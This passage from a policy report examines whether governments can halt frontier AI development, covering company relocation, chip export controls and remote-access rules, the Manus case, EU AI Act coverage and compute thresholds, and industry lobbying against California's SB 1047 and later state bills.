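A company could also abandon its American assets and rebuild abroad. The measures Redwood Research describes would probably not stop individuals from leaving with their own money. But the company would lose its weights, its American investors and access to any bank that wants to do business in the US. Redwood Research concludes that it would also lose its competitive position, unless it was already extremely far ahead.

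One could object that the location of today's chips hardly matters because chips become obsolete so quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, finds that the world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold per year since 2022. At that pace, the chips now in use will make up less than a tenth of the total in two years. A company that could buy enough new chips abroad could leave its old ones behind with little loss.

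The supply of new chips is even more concentrated than the data centres. According to Stanford HAI, Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. TSMC is outside the US, but Redwood Research points out that the US can threaten to cut chip manufacturers off from American equipment and software. Huawei is the main alternative for a company that loses access to American technology, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, its output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028.

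Even companies that nobody is trying to stop struggle to get enough chips. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the US security think tank CNAS, reports that production cannot keep up with demand and that new factories take years to build. It concludes that this shortage gives the US more leverage. A company that had defied the president would be competing with its American rivals for the same chips.

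A 2026 deal between Anthropic and xAI gives some idea of what it would cost to replace a frontier developer's compute. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of one Memphis data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of another. By comparison, the hypothetical example in the previous section assumed that a frontier developer could replace all its compute for $20 billion over five years. A developer that left would stop paying rent at home, so its extra cost would be lower than the full cost of renting abroad. But this helps only if someone abroad has that much compute to rent.

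### Whether a president would use these powers

Redwood Research expects the president, Congress and most of the public to support blocking a frontier AI developer from leaving the US. The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan called dominance in AI a "national security imperative", and the Biden administration had taken a similar view of chip manufacturing. The government has also bought a 10% stake in the chip maker Intel.

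The Trump administration's policy on chip exports, however, suggests that it might not care much if a developer moved to Canada. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China, the United States' main rival. The rule that BIS issued in January 2026 could allow exports of up to one million chips, according to the Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026).

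Redwood Research thinks a developer's departure would be different from chip sales to China. When Nvidia sells chips there, its profits and jobs stay in the US, and officials can argue that the sales make other countries rely on American technology. They could not defend a company moving its headquarters abroad on these grounds. The government can also stop chip sales later, but it would struggle to bring back a company that has left. The June order supports this reply, since it cut foreigners off from two American models even though the same administration had loosened chip exports in January.

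Moving to an ally would not necessarily help either. Redwood Research suggests that the US could limit the diplomatic damage by prosecuting only the company's leaders and denying it particular services, such as American cloud computing. The US has pressured allies before, pushing foreign banks to disclose Americans' accounts and threatening penalties to make Europeans comply with its sanctions on Iran. The June order made no exception for citizens of allied countries. A small ally that depends on American trade and protection would find it hard to shelter the company for long.

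A gradual departure would be harder to prevent because no single step would look like leaving. Suppose a developer triples its compute each year and puts two-thirds of the new capacity abroad. If it starts with all its compute in the US, it will have 44% abroad after one year and 59% after two, without removing any chips from American data centres. The Biden administration issued a rule requiring companies to keep at least half their compute in the US, but the government has since rescinded it.

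Redwood Research expects that even a slow move would cause a substantial backlash, and that the company would still struggle to do without American banks and cloud companies. The prediction of a backlash is the weaker of the two. A sudden departure would force the president to respond, but officials would have to notice a gradual one and decide when it had gone too far. By then, the company might have enough compute abroad to make its threat to leave more credible.

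Whether the president would act also depends on why the company is leaving. If he had ordered the halt himself, he would have strong reason to stop the company from resuming the project elsewhere. If the company objected to a California law, it could move to Texas, and these federal powers would not help California.

### Europe's invitation to Anthropic

The June order also gave other governments a reason to want an American developer on their territory. Later that month, Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology. The Next Web's *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (2026) reports that he proposed the EU explore "the strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union". Europe would offer legal certainty, capital and access to the EU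 market in return for a more secure supply of frontier models.

Pröll argued that Anthropic's concern for safety would suit Europe. "This company would not be constrained in Europe; it would be set free," he wrote, according to The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe*. He did not explain how his proposal would work and acknowledged that people would doubt it was possible. Anthropic did not immediately comment, according to The Telegraph India's *Austria calls on European Union to host Anthropic amid US restrictions*, and Virkkunen's office had not responded publicly by 29 June.

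The letter left open whether Anthropic would set up a European subsidiary, store data in Europe, sell a stake to European investors or make a looser arrangement. Any of these would leave the company in the US and subject to US government orders. Only a full relocation would change that, and The Decoder considers it unrealistic because Anthropic is patriotic and the Trump administration would probably retaliate. The Decoder does think Europe has a little leverage, since American developers count on European revenue to pay for training runs and data centres.

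Europe's biggest problem as a host is how little compute it has. MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a bank's summary of figures from Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve, puts the EU's share of the world's frontier AI compute below 5%. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so the EU would have fewer than about 860,000. Anthropic alone probably used over a million at the end of 2025. These are rough estimates from different sources, but they suggest that all the AI compute in the EU could not replace what Anthropic had in the US.

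Europe would also struggle to end this shortage by itself. The Recursive, a technology news site, reports that American companies supply around 70% of Europe's cloud market and that private investment in AI is nearly ten times higher in the US than in the EU. It concludes that a company could move its offices, staff and legal headquarters to Europe and still depend on American chips and cloud services. The US could stop the company by restricting either one.

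In June, the European Commission proposed laws to support European cloud, AI and chip companies. These could eventually make Europe a safer place for a developer to move. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the continent's future with AI, argues that other countries would hesitate to cut Europe off if it owned a meaningful share of the world's compute. But new data centres take years to build, and most would still need American-designed chips.

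### Manus, a company that did leave

The AI start-up Manus moved from China to Singapore in 2025. It sells an agent, a program that can carry out tasks such as browsing the internet and writing reports without step-by-step instructions. Manus is much smaller than a frontier developer, but its history shows what a government can do after a company has left the country.

Manus's parent company, Butterfly Effect, started in China in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. It launched Manus in March 2025 and raised $75 million two months later in a round led by the American investment firm Benchmark. It then closed its Chinese offices, laid off employees and reincorporated in Singapore. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) explains that the move avoided US restrictions on investment in Chinese AI companies, so the company was not leaving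 to escape Chinese regulation of AI.

On 29 December 2025, Meta announced that it was buying Manus, for a reported $2 billion or more. Chinese regulators began reviewing the deal in January, and in March they barred two of the company's co-founders from leaving China, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. On 27 April, China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), ordered the companies to undo the sale. By then the deal had closed, and Meta had built Manus's technology into some of its products. Meta said the deal complied fully with the law, as *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) reports.

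China claimed authority over Manus, a Singaporean company, because its technology came from China, according to IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*. On this reading of Chinese law, software that Chinese teams develop in China remains a Chinese asset wherever its owner registers. The NDRC's own brief announcement only prohibited foreign investment in Manus.

Reports also disagree about how much of Manus had left China. *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*, in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, describes a company that had kept only its core technical staff and stopped serving customers in China. IBTimes UK, citing the New York Times, writes that Manus's development teams were still in Beijing and Wuhan when Meta bought it. If that is correct, China's leverage over Manus came partly from people and work that had never left. The travel ban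 on the co-founders also gave the authorities leverage, which registering the company in Singapore could not remove.

Meta and Manus undid the deal, even though someone familiar with the NDRC's thinking told the Financial Times that completed deals are hard to undo, and that the order was mainly a warning to other companies and a bargaining chip before a summit between Xi and Trump. In June, Manus's early investors were planning to buy the company back at the $2 billion price, according to *Manus original investors seek to buy back AI startup from Meta* (2026). In July, the Chinese technology company Tencent was in talks to take the largest stake, according to *Tencent in talks to become Manus' largest shareholder* (Dina, 2026).

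On 11 August, Manus told some users that it would delete data they had generated since the sale. *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reports that they had until 23 August to back it up. Manus resumed independent operations on 1 September, about four months after the order.

Manus has since been moving back towards China. Global Times' *Manus builds China team, pushes for domestic comeback after Meta acquisition unwound* reports that some weeks later the company launched Manus 2.0 for users abroad, but also began assembling a team to build products for the Chinese market and was working with Chinese model developers. By mid-October, *Manus returns to China's AI agent race with US$500 million reset* (Yu, 2026) was describing the company's attempt to find opportunities outside China as a failure.

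China could decide who owned Manus after the company had left, but it did not try to stop Manus from developing or selling its product. Manus's annualised revenue reportedly grew from about $100 million at the time of the sale to between $400 million and $500 million by June 2026, while regulators were reviewing the deal and ordering the companies to reverse it. To halt a dangerous project, a government would have to do much more than decide who owns the developer.

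### Who can leave

An established American developer probably cannot leave without the president's consent, mainly because it would need a constant supply of new chips. Even if its lawyers defeated an export-control order in court, its suppliers might not want to risk their own access to American technology by supplying it. This could change if a supply chain outside US control became large enough to support frontier training, but that is unlikely before 2030, given Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei. Chinese developers face other obstacles. According to IBTimes UK, China now requires government approval before American investors can invest in Moonshot AI, StepFun or ByteDance, three of its major AI companies.

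A start-up can leave much more easily, as Manus did within months of raising money. But its home government may want it back once it becomes valuable. Small (2026) writes in *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus* that the order alarmed founders and investors who had hoped to take the same route through Singapore. Duncan Clark, an early adviser to Alibaba, told CNBC that founders would now know that "if you start in China, you stay in China". Some may instead start abroad, before they have built anything China could claim.

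A research team can leave most easily, because it has no company to move. For example, three people who had left Google DeepMind and Meta founded the French developer Mistral. A team that leaves cannot legally take controlled weights with it, and Redwood Research doubts that what the team's members remember would be enough to compete with American companies. But the team could undermine a halt without being competitive. If a government halts a project because its model is dangerous, and former employees rebuild that model abroad two years later, the model may still be dangerous even if it is far behind the frontier by then.

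## Moving the work without moving the company

A developer that cannot leave its home country may still be able to put part of its work beyond a regulator's reach. It can train a model abroad, rent foreign chips over the internet, make a foreign company responsible for a product, release a model in some countries only, or keep a model for its own use. These options are cheaper than relocating because the headquarters and most staff stay where they are. They differ in how they affect a government's ability to halt a project.

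| What the company does | Effect on a halt of development | Effect on a halt of deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Trains in another country | The home government can still order the company to stop, but cannot inspect the site or shut it down | None, if customers are at home |
| Rents foreign chips remotely | The same, and the company has no building or shipments of its own that would reveal the project | None, if customers are at home |
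| Makes a foreign company responsible | The order may go to a company that does not control the work | Fines and orders are harder to enforce |
| Releases the model in some markets only | None, because the work continues | The excluded country gets what a halt would have given it, but other countries do not |
| Keeps the model for internal use | The work escapes any rule that starts at release | There is no release to stop |

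### Training where the law is lighter

Copyright gives developers an unusually clear reason to train abroad. Training involves copying, and copying done abroad may escape a country's copyright law, as in the Google Books case. In 2025, the UK government consulted on how copyright should apply to AI training. In response, OpenAI argued that such rules affect where companies train and asked for a broad exception that would let developers mine text and data without permission.

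The argument had some basis in law. In the same year, the picture agency Getty Images dropped its claim about the training of the image generator Stable Diffusion from a lawsuit in London. Getty had no evidence that the developer, Stability AI, had trained the model in the UK, even though the company is based there.

OpenAI's submission is weaker evidence of what companies do. OpenAI wanted the law changed, so it had an interest in telling ministers that the country would lose investment if the law stayed the same. Industrial electricity is expensive in Britain, so a company that needs hundreds of megawatts might train elsewhere whatever the copyright rules. If it did, its choice would not show which reason mattered.

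A developer that moves its work abroad but keeps its company at home would find a halt harder to escape than a copyright claim, because its home government can also restrict what it does abroad.

### Chinese developers and rented chips

The best-documented cases of training abroad involve Chinese companies. The US has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese developers could still rent time on the same chips in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the world's top importers of these chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reports that the share of Nvidia's revenue billed to Singapore rose from 8% to 22% after the controls took effect, but a billing address does not show where the chips went.

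The Shanghai start-up INF Tech reportedly gained access to about 2,300 Nvidia chips in Indonesia. According to Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, a Polish summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, the deal was worth up to $100 million, and the Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding its Chinese customer. Alibaba and TikTok's owner ByteDance also reportedly trained their Qwen and Doubao models in rented data centres in South-East Asia.

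The Institute for Progress estimates that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. The institute made these projections before the US tightened its rules in November 2026.

The US chip controls were probably the main reason for this. Malaysia's fairly cheap land and power also attract data centres from all over the world, as 황 (2026) points out in *美 정부, 中 기업의 해외 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단 추진*. This helps explain why Chinese developers chose Malaysia over other countries, but not why they left China. *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times, says that China matches or beats the US in access to energy but is at least ten years behind in making the best chips. Chinese developers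 were therefore looking abroad for chips rather than electricity.

Distance does not seem to have stopped Chinese companies from training models abroad. Latency, the delay while data travels between a user and a data centre, matters when a customer is waiting for an answer, but no customer is waiting during a training run. In a comment on the newsletter ChinaTalk, a reader disputes an analyst's claim that latency prevents Chinese companies from using overseas chips for large-scale training, and suggests that China's limits on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle. The comment is weak evidence, but the reported training of Qwen and Doubao in South-East Asia supports it.

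These cases show that a developer can train a major model on machines it doesn't own, in a country where it has few staff. A government trying to halt a project at home would therefore have to look for it in foreign data centres too. But these companies were getting around a foreign government's restriction, and Beijing did not object. When the US tightened its rules, China's commerce ministry condemned the change. The cases therefore don't show that a Chinese developer could defy an order from Beijing, which could still detain the company's managers.

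### The gap in US export law

US export law covers sending an item abroad, sending it from one foreign country to another, and transferring it within a foreign country. None of these happens when a company in Shanghai rents time on a chip that stays in Jakarta. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that BIS had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. Cloud companies had relied on this understanding for nearly twenty years, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

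In October 2023, BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. The rule did not specify whether this included a company that only rented the chips, so a Chinese developer that could not buy them could apparently still rent them.

The US may have had reasons to leave the gap open. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggested in May that unregulated cloud access let the government see what Chinese technology companies were doing, kept customers for American cloud companies and preserved leverage for later. If so, closing the gap would risk losing these benefits, because Chinese developers may move to Chinese chips, where the US can see less of their work and cannot cut off their access.

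A bill before the U.S. Congress, the *Remote Access Security Act*, would close the gap by adding "remote access" to the activities that the Commerce Department can control. The definition has several parts:

- A foreign person uses an item that is subject to US export law.
- The person does so through a network, such as the internet or a cloud service, from somewhere other than the item's location.
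- The person does so purposefully, knowingly, recklessly or negligently.
- The Secretary of Commerce has determined that the use could pose a serious risk to US national security or foreign policy.

The bill would authorize the Commerce Department to write rules, require licences and impose penalties, but would not itself ban anything. The department would have to keep two congressional committees informed but would not need their approval.

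The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a Senate version the month before, but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach three other chip bills to the annual defence package. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* does not name the Act among them. It therefore remains a bill, and its fate will probably depend on the next Congress unless the Senate acts quickly.

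The same gap affects finished models. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet, and that it is unclear whether using a model remotely counts as an export. A remote user receives the model's answers, but the weights stay on the developer's servers.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

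On 19 November 2026, before the Senate had acted, BIS brought into force an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the main provision requires a licence to export advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the exporter knows that the data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran.

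The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. National Law Review calculates that 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or five racks of the newer GB200, would exceed it. INF Tech's chips in Indonesia reportedly filled 32 such racks, nearly seven times the limit. The rule adds up the processing performance of data centres that share work through a network, so splitting a project between connected sites does not keep it under the limit.

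Because US law covers items rather than services, the rule controls what happens to the chips. If a data centre abroad starts renting its existing chips to a Chinese developer, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence. This can apply to chips installed long before, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

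A court might find that BIS has gone beyond its powers. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to control remote access. WilmerHale says it is unclear whether existing law supports the whole rule. BIS also says its 2023 rule already covered data centres whose main remote user was a Chinese company. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past arrangements contestable, and those claims are hard to reconcile with its earlier advice that renting out computing power was not an export.

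The rule does not cover data centres in the US, because a chip that stays in the country is not an export. The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* points out that Chinese companies can still lease data centres there. The Remote Access Security Act would go further, because its definition depends on the user's location rather than on whether the chip has left the country.

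The rule also leaves American developers largely free to train abroad. It now requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts recipients with a US headquarters or parent if the supplier reports to BIS every month. These reports would help the US government find an American developer's foreign chips, but not learn what the developer was training on them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS formally removed the Biden administration's control on certain model weights at the same time. BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the wider rule containing that control.

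It is too early to tell how well the rule works, but Chinese companies expect it to slow them down. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said it would probably affect its next models' training timelines, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*. Bankers were reconsidering a plan to finance chips that a Singaporean cloud company, Aolani, would rent to ByteDance. But DeepSeek was reportedly already training its next flagship model on Huawei's chips. If that training succeeds, controlling foreign data centres would delay Chinese frontier training but not stop it.

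### Making another company responsible

Industry insiders told the Wall Street Journal that Chinese AI companies were exploring access to US and European data centres through local entities without obvious ties to China. The insiders considered this risky and expected the companies to struggle to find enough chips in one place to train a new model. Such an arrangement could be evasion rather than arbitrage if the local entity hides who is using the chips.

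BIS anticipated the problem, so it based the rule on the ultimate parent company and requires exporters to find out whether a data centre's customers are under direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. If the data centre refuses to provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew about a prohibited use unless the exporter can resolve the doubt. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule also covers a permitted customer that uses the chips to train or supply models for a Chinese company.

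A law that covers only a project's registered owner is easier to avoid than one that also covers whoever controls or benefits from the project. The broader law costs more to administer because chip sellers have to investigate their customers' customers and ordinary companies have to disclose more about their business. It can still fail to cover a company that controls a project through loans or contracts.

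The EU AI Act assigns most of its duties for general-purpose models to the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. A foreign provider must appoint an EU representative, whom officials can contact and ask for documents. But the representative may have no access to the chips or weights, so an order to stop training would still have to reach the developer.

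### Releasing a model in some markets only

Several companies have delayed or withheld AI products in the EU. Google opened its chatbot Bard to more than 180 countries in May 2023, but did not launch it in the EU until July, after questions from the Irish privacy regulator. OpenAI released its video generator Sora in the US in December 2024 and in the EU at the end of February 2025. Apple announced in June 2024 that it would not release its AI features in the EU that year, and brought them to iPhones there in spring 2025.

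Meta went further with its Llama models, whose weights people can download. In July 2024, it said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which process images as well as text, in the EU. The licence for Llama 3.2, released that September, gave people living in the EU and companies based there no rights to the multimodal models. It still allowed people in the EU to use products that others had built with those models.

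These companies gave different reasons. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, while Meta complained about unpredictable regulation after a dispute over training on Europeans' posts. Companies also stagger launches because they lack computing capacity or have not finished a translation, so a delay is not always a response to a law. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply only in August 2025, after all these examples, so they may have influenced the companies' plans but did not yet bind them.

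Selective release does not fully protect the country the developer leaves out. A criminal elsewhere could use the model to attack European computers, and a licence that excludes Europeans does not stop someone from sending them a copy of the weights. A government that wants to protect its citizens from such uses by halting deployment needs other countries to stop the release too.

### What the EU AI Act covers

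The AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, so a developer that wants European customers gains little by training in a country with lighter rules. Under the Act's recitals, the introductory passages that guide courts in interpreting it, every provider on the EU market should also have a policy to comply with EU copyright law, wherever it trained the model. UK copyright law is territorial and had no such provision for Getty Images to rely on.

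The Act also leaves much of a model's development outside its scope. It excludes models made and used only for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. This spares universities and small companies from following the rules for commercial products for every experiment. But frontier developers also do their largest training runs before release, when a government would most want to be able to stop a dangerous project.

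The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A provider must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the Act's compute threshold, and it may learn this before training ends. The Commission could therefore find out early about a model headed for the European market, but notification alone does not stop the model's development or release.

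Internal use is harder to classify. According to the recitals, a model counts as being on the market if a company builds it into its own commercial product, but not if the company uses it purely internally, in ways that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A developer that uses an unreleased model to help build its successor could argue that this is internal research, while a regulator could reply that it is essential to the next product.

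Legislators could avoid this gap by applying some duties from the start of a large training run, or whenever a company uses a sufficiently capable model internally. They would then be regulating research, some of which never leads to a product, and would need to protect the developer's secrets. They would also need jurisdiction based on territory or nationality, because they can't threaten to withdraw market access from a company that sells nothing in their country. The US is better placed than the EU to adopt such a rule, since most frontier developers and most of their chips are there.

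### Why a compute threshold misses some gains

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, the basic calculations that chips perform. Its provider must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The US used a threshold ten times higher in an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Training on 758 H100 chips, enough to exceed the limit in the BIS rule, would take over a year to reach the EU threshold if the chips ran at 40% of their top speed at 16-bit precision.

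Regulators like compute thresholds because they can often apply them before training starts. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that larger training runs had long produced better models fairly predictably. Such runs also need huge numbers of chips, so a threshold focuses regulation on a few rich companies and leaves most others alone.

The amount of computation in a training run is roughly

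training compute = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of learned numbers in the model and D is the number of tokens, or small pieces of text, it learns from. Caputo says that leading models seemed to use around 15 trillion tokens. With that much text, a model reaches the EU threshold at about 111 billion learned numbers.

The formula does not include the computation used when people run the model. Producing one token takes about 2 × N operations, so a 1,000-token answer from this model takes about 2.2 × 10<sup>14</sup>. A "reasoning" model might write 100,000 tokens of intermediate work before it answers, which takes 100 times as much computation. This can greatly improve the answer to a difficult question, but none of it counts as training. A model just below the threshold could therefore outperform one just above it by using more computation to answer.

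Developers can also improve a model by giving it tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, or by connecting several copies so they can divide a task. Better training methods can produce the same ability with fewer operations. A smaller model can learn from a larger one's answers, which takes much less computation than training the larger model did.

The Act's drafters anticipated some of this. The threshold refers to the cumulative compute used for training, and the recitals count fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data before deployment toward that total. Caputo thinks regulators would have to stretch this wording quite far to cover the gains from reasoning. He also warns that the Act's rules for the riskiest AI apply to "models", although much of the risk may come from systems and agents built around them.

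The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. But it would first have to know about the model, which is easier with a few famous companies than with dozens of small ones. Caputo expected the number of companies to grow because he thought ever larger training runs were bringing diminishing returns, a claim that other researchers already disputed when he wrote in early 2025. Even if he was wrong about diminishing returns, the threshold can miss capable models, because the other methods add to the gains from larger runs.

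This matters more for smaller models and for improvements to finished ones than for the leading developers' main models, since GPT-4 already qualified in 2023. If a government halted every training run above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a developer could still make an existing model more capable by giving it better tools and more time to reason. To stop that, the government would also have to restrict how the developer runs the model.

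Caputo recommends that governments also monitor data, the compute that models use after training, and new algorithms. Legislators could instead base the rule on what a model can do, which would cover gains from any method. But a developer has to build a model before anyone can test it, so a capability test cannot prevent a dangerous training run. A law could use compute to decide which projects need attention early and capability tests to catch the models that this misses.

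## Lobbying and exit threats against powers to stop AI projects

A company that persuades legislators to drop a law does not have to work around it. AI companies have lobbied, gone to court, paid for election campaigns and threatened to leave, and many of the rules they opposed ended up weaker. But most of those rules dealt with paperwork, discrimination or liability, and even their original versions would not have let a government stop a project. It therefore matters in each episode whether industry pressure removed or weakened a power to halt projects or some other requirement.

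### Threats to leave

In May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act, but "if we can't comply we will cease operating." The European Parliament was about to add duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as disclosing the copyrighted material in their training data. Thierry Breton, the European commissioner responsible for the Act, dismissed the remark as attempted blackmail. Within days, Altman wrote that OpenAI had "no plans to leave". The Parliament adopted its version of the Act in June with the new duties included, and OpenAI continued to operate in the EU.

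Despite the threat, the final Act lets the European Commission halt a model's deployment by making the provider restrict, withdraw or recall it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the US think tank CSIS, reports that EU legislators never considered going further and creating an authority to order a shutdown.

OpenAI's quieter lobbying may have achieved more. Time reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had asked EU officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk, and that the Parliament's draft later matched some of its requests. This spared OpenAI some duties but was unrelated to the power to stop a model.

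In September 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California as a last resort, because they feared that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, would block their plan to restructure the company. OpenAI denied that it planned to leave. In October, Bonta and Delaware's attorney general accepted a revised plan, and Bonta announced that OpenAI had promised to stay in California.

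The two attorneys general were using their authority over charities, which applied because a non-profit controls OpenAI. They could block a restructuring under that authority, but not a model. The agreement confirmed that a safety committee on the non-profit's board can halt a release, but the committee belongs to OpenAI and no official can make it do so.

Only the third case, California's SB 1047, involved a power to halt AI projects. In August 2024, OpenAI's Jason Kwon wrote to the bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Kwon was predicting what other people would do, not threatening that OpenAI would leave. Wiener replied that the bill applied to any company doing business in California, wherever it was headquartered. A developer could therefore have escaped the bill only by giving up its Californian customers,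 which makes leaving unattractive and a threat to leave hard to believe.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so nobody knows whether developers would have left California because of it. They stayed when the state passed a lighter law a year later, but they had much less reason to leave over that law.

### SB 1047 and the power to stop training

SB 1047 went further than any later state bill because it covered development as well as deployment. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version both houses passed that August, applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer had to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and switching off the model and every modified version the developer controlled. The definition left out copies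 that other people controlled, so a shutdown would not have recalled a model whose weights the developer had already published.

The bill would also have banned developers from releasing or internally using any covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. Developers could have continued to train such a model and carry out reasonable evaluations of it.

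Requiring developers to build an off switch does not by itself give the state the power to use it. Developers would have had to state in writing when they would shut a model down, but they would have chosen those conditions themselves. To force a shutdown, the attorney general would have had to sue and win an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something. The developer could not have argued that stopping was technically impossible, because it would already have been required to have the switch ready.

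*SB 1047*, a California Assembly analysis from mid-2024, describes a second way to halt training. Companies that ran large computing clusters would have had to be able to shut down any resources a customer was using to train an advanced model. If a developer refused to obey an order, the state could have turned to the developer's cloud provider.

Industry pressure weakened the bill before it reached the governor. The version that the law firm Benesch describes would have required developers to make a "positive safety determination", which meant testing a model enough to reasonably exclude hazardous capabilities. A new Frontier Model Division in the state government would have reviewed developers' yearly certifications. In July 2024, Anthropic asked legislators to remove the division and to limit the state's power to enforce the bill before any harm had occurred. In August, legislators replaced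 the division with a smaller board and largely limited fines to violations that had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. Wiener said the amendments addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and others in the industry.

This is unusually good evidence of influence, because a company publicly made a specific request, the text changed to match it and the author acknowledged the connection. The amendments left California with less expertise and less power to punish carelessness early. They kept the shutdown duty and the attorney general's ability to seek an injunction. Pillsbury, another law firm, notes that fines could still reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for repeat violations.

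Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had opposed the bill, as had prominent Democrats such as Nancy Pelosi. Elon Musk supported it, and Anthropic wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom said that a law covering only the largest models could give people a "false sense of security", since smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

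That is a reason to cover more models rather than to give up the power to stop them. Newsom may have had other motives, such as keeping the industry's support, and a governor who gave in to pressure would be unlikely to say so. There were also reasons to doubt the bill apart from industry pressure. Experts told CSIS that even committed European supporters of AI safety would have found it too burdensome at the time. Companies fought SB 1047 and it failed, but Newsom might not have signed it even if they had kept quiet.

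### What the later state bills contained

| Bill | Power to stop a model in the first text | Power to stop a model in the final text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Duty to be able to shut down fully; courts could order a shutdown | Shutdown duty kept; ban on dangerous releases; injunctions | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | None | None; injunctions only in whistleblower cases | Signed, September 2025 |
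| California SB 813 | None; a developer could lose its certification | None | Not enacted in 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | Ban on dangerous releases, which a court could enforce by injunction | Ban removed; injunctions reportedly available against breaches of the remaining duties | Signed, December 2025 |
| Illinois SB 315 | No kill switch known | No kill switch; outside audits required | Approved, 2026 |

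After the veto, Wiener wrote SB 53, a disclosure-based bill that requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. The attorney general can seek fines, but Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) mentions injunctions only as a remedy for whistleblowers. Legislators never included a power to halt AI projects, so companies did not need to lobby for its removal.

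Companies opposed the bill anyway. Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass*, an issue of a weekly AI policy newsletter, reported in September 2025 that they were arguing, mostly in private in Wiener's office, that it would create needless paperwork and expose trade secrets. Legislators had removed a requirement for outside audits a week earlier. The California Assembly's *SB 53*, an official analysis, lists other late changes. Legislators raised the annual revenue at which a developer counts as large from $100 million to $500 million and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers.

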